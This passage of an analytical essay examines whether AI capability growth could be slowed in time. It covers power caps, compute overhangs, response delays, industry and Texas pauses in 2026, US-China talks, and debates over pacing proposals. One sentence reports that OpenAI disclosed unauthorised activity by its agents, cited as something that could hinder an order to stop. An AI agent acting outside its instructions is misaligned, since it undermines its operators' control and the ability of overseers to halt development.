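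The proof also needs a fixed maximum capability gain per bit. Much algorithmic progress comes from getting more capability out of each operation, so a maximum estimated from current methods could soon be too low. A maximum high enough to remain valid as methods improve may be too high to constrain growth. Under Landauer's principle, a gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second at room temperature, whereas a gigawatt of H100s performs only about 10^21 operations a second.

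Even where the guarantee holds, it rules out only a singularity, so capability could still double every week. Another problem is that the paper measures capability by how close a model's errors come to their lowest possible values on a fixed set of tests. This score has a maximum, so it could not reach infinity with or without a power cap. The paper also omits the detailed design of the controls, and an operator could not use it to work out which power limit would keep capability below a chosen level.

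Power caps can still lower the pace, and meters make them easy to check. But computing power at the largest sites has grown 3.3-fold a year while their electrical capacity has grown 2.3-fold, so computing power per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. A site with fixed power could keep gaining compute at about that rate by replacing its chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that better software improves all existing chips, whereas better hardware helps only through new ones.

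### Hardware stored up during a pause

A common objection to pausing large training runs is that progress might jump suddenly when they resume, because companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep finding better algorithms during the pause. If chip capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 1.5-fold, a two-year pause would leave developers with about 15 times the effective compute they had at the start. Researchers call this buildup an overhang. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project worries developers could use the idle chips to make extremely fast progress if an international agreement ended.

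In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples every year, including during a pause. A 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months, because the chips stored during the pause make up for the rest of the lost time.

A pause need not let chips accumulate. If an agreement also stopped the stock of chips from growing, only the 2.25-fold algorithmic gain would remain in the two-year example. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they had no better models to sell. A regulator could instead control how development resumes. After a one-year pause in Gan's scenario, a company could follow its original path a year late while using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The rest could go to safety research or customers.

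Gan also argues that catching up quickly can reduce risk. In the scenario, part of the danger builds up each month that a risky model exists, and part comes from each step to a more capable one. A faster company takes the same steps but spends less time at each dangerous level. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent. A pause starting after month 12.8 would raise the probability, because the company would be waiting with a much more dangerous model.

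This reply assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. People who worry about an overhang usually think the opposite, since a fast jump leaves less time to test each model and respond to problems. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if they are right. Most of the benefit of a pause in the scenario comes from safety research anyway. If the company moves its compute for capability research to safety research for the first year and then follows its original path, the probability falls to 15 per cent, but this figure depends on an assumed productivity of safety research that nobody has measured.

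*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but warns that the trade-offs can sometimes make the available options not worth taking.

A pause also becomes harder to enforce as hardware accumulates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop at the current frontier. With more compute, a country that secretly resumes development reaches the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. In one worked example, the agreement remains sustainable for 18.9 months. Limiting the growth of chips would slow this loss of response time, but a ban on large training runs alone would not.

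## Whether growth past the threshold could still be slowed

A control comes too late if growth reaches the level people want to avoid before the control takes effect. People have to notice the danger, agree on a measure and put it into practice, so control requires that

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until growth reaches that level

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold (4.5 × 3). If a government takes twelve months after the first warning sign to put in place a working way to slow development, developers will by then have 13.5 times the effective compute they had at the time of the warning. If AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of growth happen in those twelve months, they will have about 182 times as much.

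| Total delay | Growth in effective compute, usual pace | Growth, twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 6 weeks | 1.35× | 1.8× |
| 3 months | 1.9× | 3.7× |
| 12 months | 13.5× | 182× |
| 18 months | 50× | 2,460× |

Suppose the level to avoid is a hundred times today's effective compute, and a response takes twelve months. At the usual pace, developers would reach that level in 21 months, so the response would come in time. At twice the pace, they would reach it in less than 11 months, and the response would come too late.

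Neither result depends on whether growth sustains itself. In Burtsev's model, an acceleration just above the threshold can take a decade to double its lead, which leaves plenty of time to respond. Ordinary growth funded by investors can still be too fast for a slow legislature to respond in time. Crossing the threshold matters because the growth rate then keeps rising, so estimates of the remaining time based on today's rate will be too long.

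Detecting an acceleration may use up much of the time available to slow it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors this autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but she reads METR's evidence as showing that it already has. She also finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. One year of faster progress can't show whether the acceleration compounds, but if it does, even a law that passed within a year could be too late.

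### What a stop would leave behind

Suppose governments ordered companies to stop developing frontier models. Some of what drives growth would remain, and the rest would run down at different speeds:

| Source of growth | After a stop | If development resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Anyone can still use them | Available at once |
| Copied model weights | Nobody can recall them | Available at once |
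| Installed chips | They work until owners switch them off or they wear out | Available at once |
| New chips | Deliveries end once suppliers have filled their orders | Months, or years if factories have closed |
| Power for new sites | Utilities can refuse connections | Months to years |
| Funding | Investors stop paying for expansion | Depends on their confidence |
| Staff | People gradually move to other work | Months to hire and train |

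Methods spread even without formal publication. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions blog posts, conversations at house parties, espionage and distillation as ways American ideas reach Chinese developers. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in files that a thief can copy and use to run the model elsewhere. Better security therefore helps most if it is in place before a company trains a dangerous model.

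Growth could slow sharply even if all of this knowledge survived. If chip deliveries ended and existing chips wore out evenly over five years, the stock would shrink by a fifth in the first year. If efficiency growth also slowed to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow only 1.2-fold that year (1.5 × 0.8) instead of 13.5-fold. If efficiency kept rising threefold, effective compute would grow 2.4-fold.

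That calculation assumes the software loop doesn't sustain itself. If it does, governments would also have to restrict how companies use the chips already installed, and more strictly than if they had acted earlier.

Switching off a data centre takes hours, so AI growth would need a doubling time of hours to outpace a shutdown. A reactor past its second threshold does gain power too fast for any control rod to stop it. With AI doubling times of weeks or months, most of the delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

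### Pressure to keep going

Companies and governments may be unwilling to slow growth even if they have a way to do it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask it to slow AI development immediately.

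Companies have little time to spare before a rival overtakes them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

But a leader that slows down also slows its followers. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It puts them 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change.

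ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. The argument is strongest for delayed releases, which, as the article acknowledges, don't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. Limits on compute or automated research do slow that growth, but they would also shrink the United States' lead. A lead of about a year could allow months of delay, but not many years.

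Money already spent on chips also creates pressure to keep them running. The five largest American builders of data centres are spending at a rate of $920 billion a year. If they write off a year's spending evenly over five years, it costs them about $500 million a day whether or not the chips are running. Owners would fight hard against an order to switch chips off. A ban on training alone would hurt them less, because they could use the same chips to serve customers.

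Anthropic now also has public shareholders, having raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", yet its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day that Amodei's announcement of a six-week training delay made headlines. It also points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they don't seem to have seen it as a serious loss.

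Dependence on AI is a greater obstacle to withdrawing existing models than to halting their improvement. A hospital that relies on today's model could keep using it during a ban on training better ones. AI companies would lose more from such a ban, since they use their newest models for research and their staff report large gains from them. Dependence could also spread quickly. Noah Smith, citing studies of electrification and computerised machines, notes in Noahpinion that a new technology tends to raise productivity rapidly once it is useful enough to adopt.

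AI systems that act outside their instructions could make it harder to carry out an order to stop. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

Despite these pressures, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in 2026 without a law that required it, and Texas held up new data centres:

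| What stopped | Start | Length | Status at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's frontier training | Summer | Two weeks | Ended in August |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September | 11 days | Ended on 1 October |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | November | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |
| Texas grid connections for large data centres | 3 August | Nearly four months so far | No public sign of an end |
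| Texas environmental permits for data centres | 21 September | Eight weeks | Ended on 16 November |

OpenAI moved resources towards safety during the August pause, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks, and it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. The September pause followed another security failure. OpenAI used it to find and fix weaknesses in its defences, and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

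At the usual pace, effective compute grows by about 8 per cent in 11 days, so the pause made little difference to growth. The pause does show that a company can stop its most important training quickly and bear the cost alone. But OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A competitor that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long. A treaty that relied on such announcements would have the same problem.

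Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident forced it. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than a hundred others, and will postpone the training run again if its defences aren't good enough by January.

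Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time. If efficiency triples every year, it rises by 13 per cent in six weeks, so the January run would start with better methods than a November run. Anthropic also released new versions of its models in September and November.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the pause because they saw neither the original schedule nor the work that replaced it. This is a fair criticism of the exact dates. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

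A longer delay earlier in the year probably did even less to slow research. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and gave up much of a several-month market lead. By April, however, its staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in their work, so the delay did not keep the model out of Anthropic's own research.

### The Texas grid pause

Texas held up new data centres for longer than either company held up training. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of new data centres that would connect to the state's grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits.

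The permits have resumed, but the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public notice by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

The pause affected less construction than the headlines suggested. More than 1,800 projects had requested 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand, and the regulator's chair said much of that demand would never arrive. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier. That is still more than twice the 29.6 gigawatts that AI data centres used worldwide in late 2025, though some of the projects aren't data centres and others may never go ahead.

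The pause on environmental permits was also incomplete. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Soon after reviews resumed, SpaceX received an air pollution permit for a planned $24 billion data centre.

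Opponents of the projects worried mainly about electricity, water and pollution, as did the local campaigners who had helped stop at least 20 American projects earlier in the year. People can therefore slow the growth of compute without agreeing about the risks of AI. But they may stop opposing a project once the company brings its own power supply or uses less water.

The political pressure continues. On 3 November, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Neither pause switched off an existing data centre.

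### Washington and Beijing

National governments have done less to slow growth. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies agreed on 29 September to an accord under which the companies "self-police" AI development, with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. Better auditing could reveal problems sooner, but it doesn't limit how fast a company may train new models.

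*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would begin regular talks by November. The talks could also help with detection. They include an exchange of testing practices and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

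Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

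At the same summit, Trump acknowledged that AI poses some dangers and called for managing them carefully, but said he would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He argued that the United States leads the field and shouldn't destroy its enormous potential. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

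The United States restricts China's access to compute. Three days before the summit, it tightened its export controls, including those on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. These measures could slow China's compute growth, but their purpose is to preserve an American lead. They may also make China less willing to accept joint limits.

Trump has about two years left in office. If effective compute keeps growing at the usual pace, it will increase 182-fold in that time.

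### Pausing, slowing down or preparing

Industry leaders have become more willing to endorse a slower pace. In September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject, the four biggest AI laboratories did so within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Agreeing on what this means in practice has taken longer, and Amodei was still asking for a federal law more than four months after the employees' statement.

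*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose great benefits. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He wants a law that lets authorities block dangerous training runs and makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this waiting period, which exempts safety and security research.

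A waiting period lengthens the feedback loop and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 2, a 14-day wait would barely change the 1.3-year doubling time of a lead, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to about 1.6 years. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so evaluators could do similar work in 90 days but not in 14.

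OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Amodei's essay within hours. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Such a limit would require reliably measuring capability well beyond the human level, which is already difficult with existing benchmarks.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that Amodei's measures don't go far enough. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If China insisted on racing anyway, Lifland would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

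Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. If AI systems can help solve the problem within a year or two, a slowdown in the United States might provide much of the time needed. Lifland expects the problem to take many years to solve, much longer than any American lead over China. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

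Noah Smith doubts that slowing down would achieve much. He argues that if some level of AI capability sets off an explosion, progress will reach that level sooner or later. Halving the pace might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Smith thinks a frightened enough world could slow AI down but not stop it. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. Smith also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

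The reproduction number depends on how companies use AI as well as on what the AI can do, so the threshold is not the fixed level of capability that this argument assumes. Strict human checks or a shortage of chips for experiments can keep the number below 1 even if the same model would push it above 1 in an unrestricted laboratory. People could therefore reach a given capability without starting an explosion, as long as they kept the restrictions in place. Vinge's objection applies to that condition, because as efficiency rises, the same research needs fewer chips and more groups could ignore the rules.

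The extra years could also be more useful than Smith suggests. If the pace halves, effective compute grows 3.7-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, and the hundredfold increase in the earlier example takes 42 months instead of 21. A government that needed two years to detect the danger, pass a law and enforce it would then act in time.

Smith's other point is harder to answer. AI has progressed extremely fast without an explosion, and he expects the present pace to make it superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. If superhuman AI is what people need to prepare for, they may run out of time even if growth never passes the threshold.
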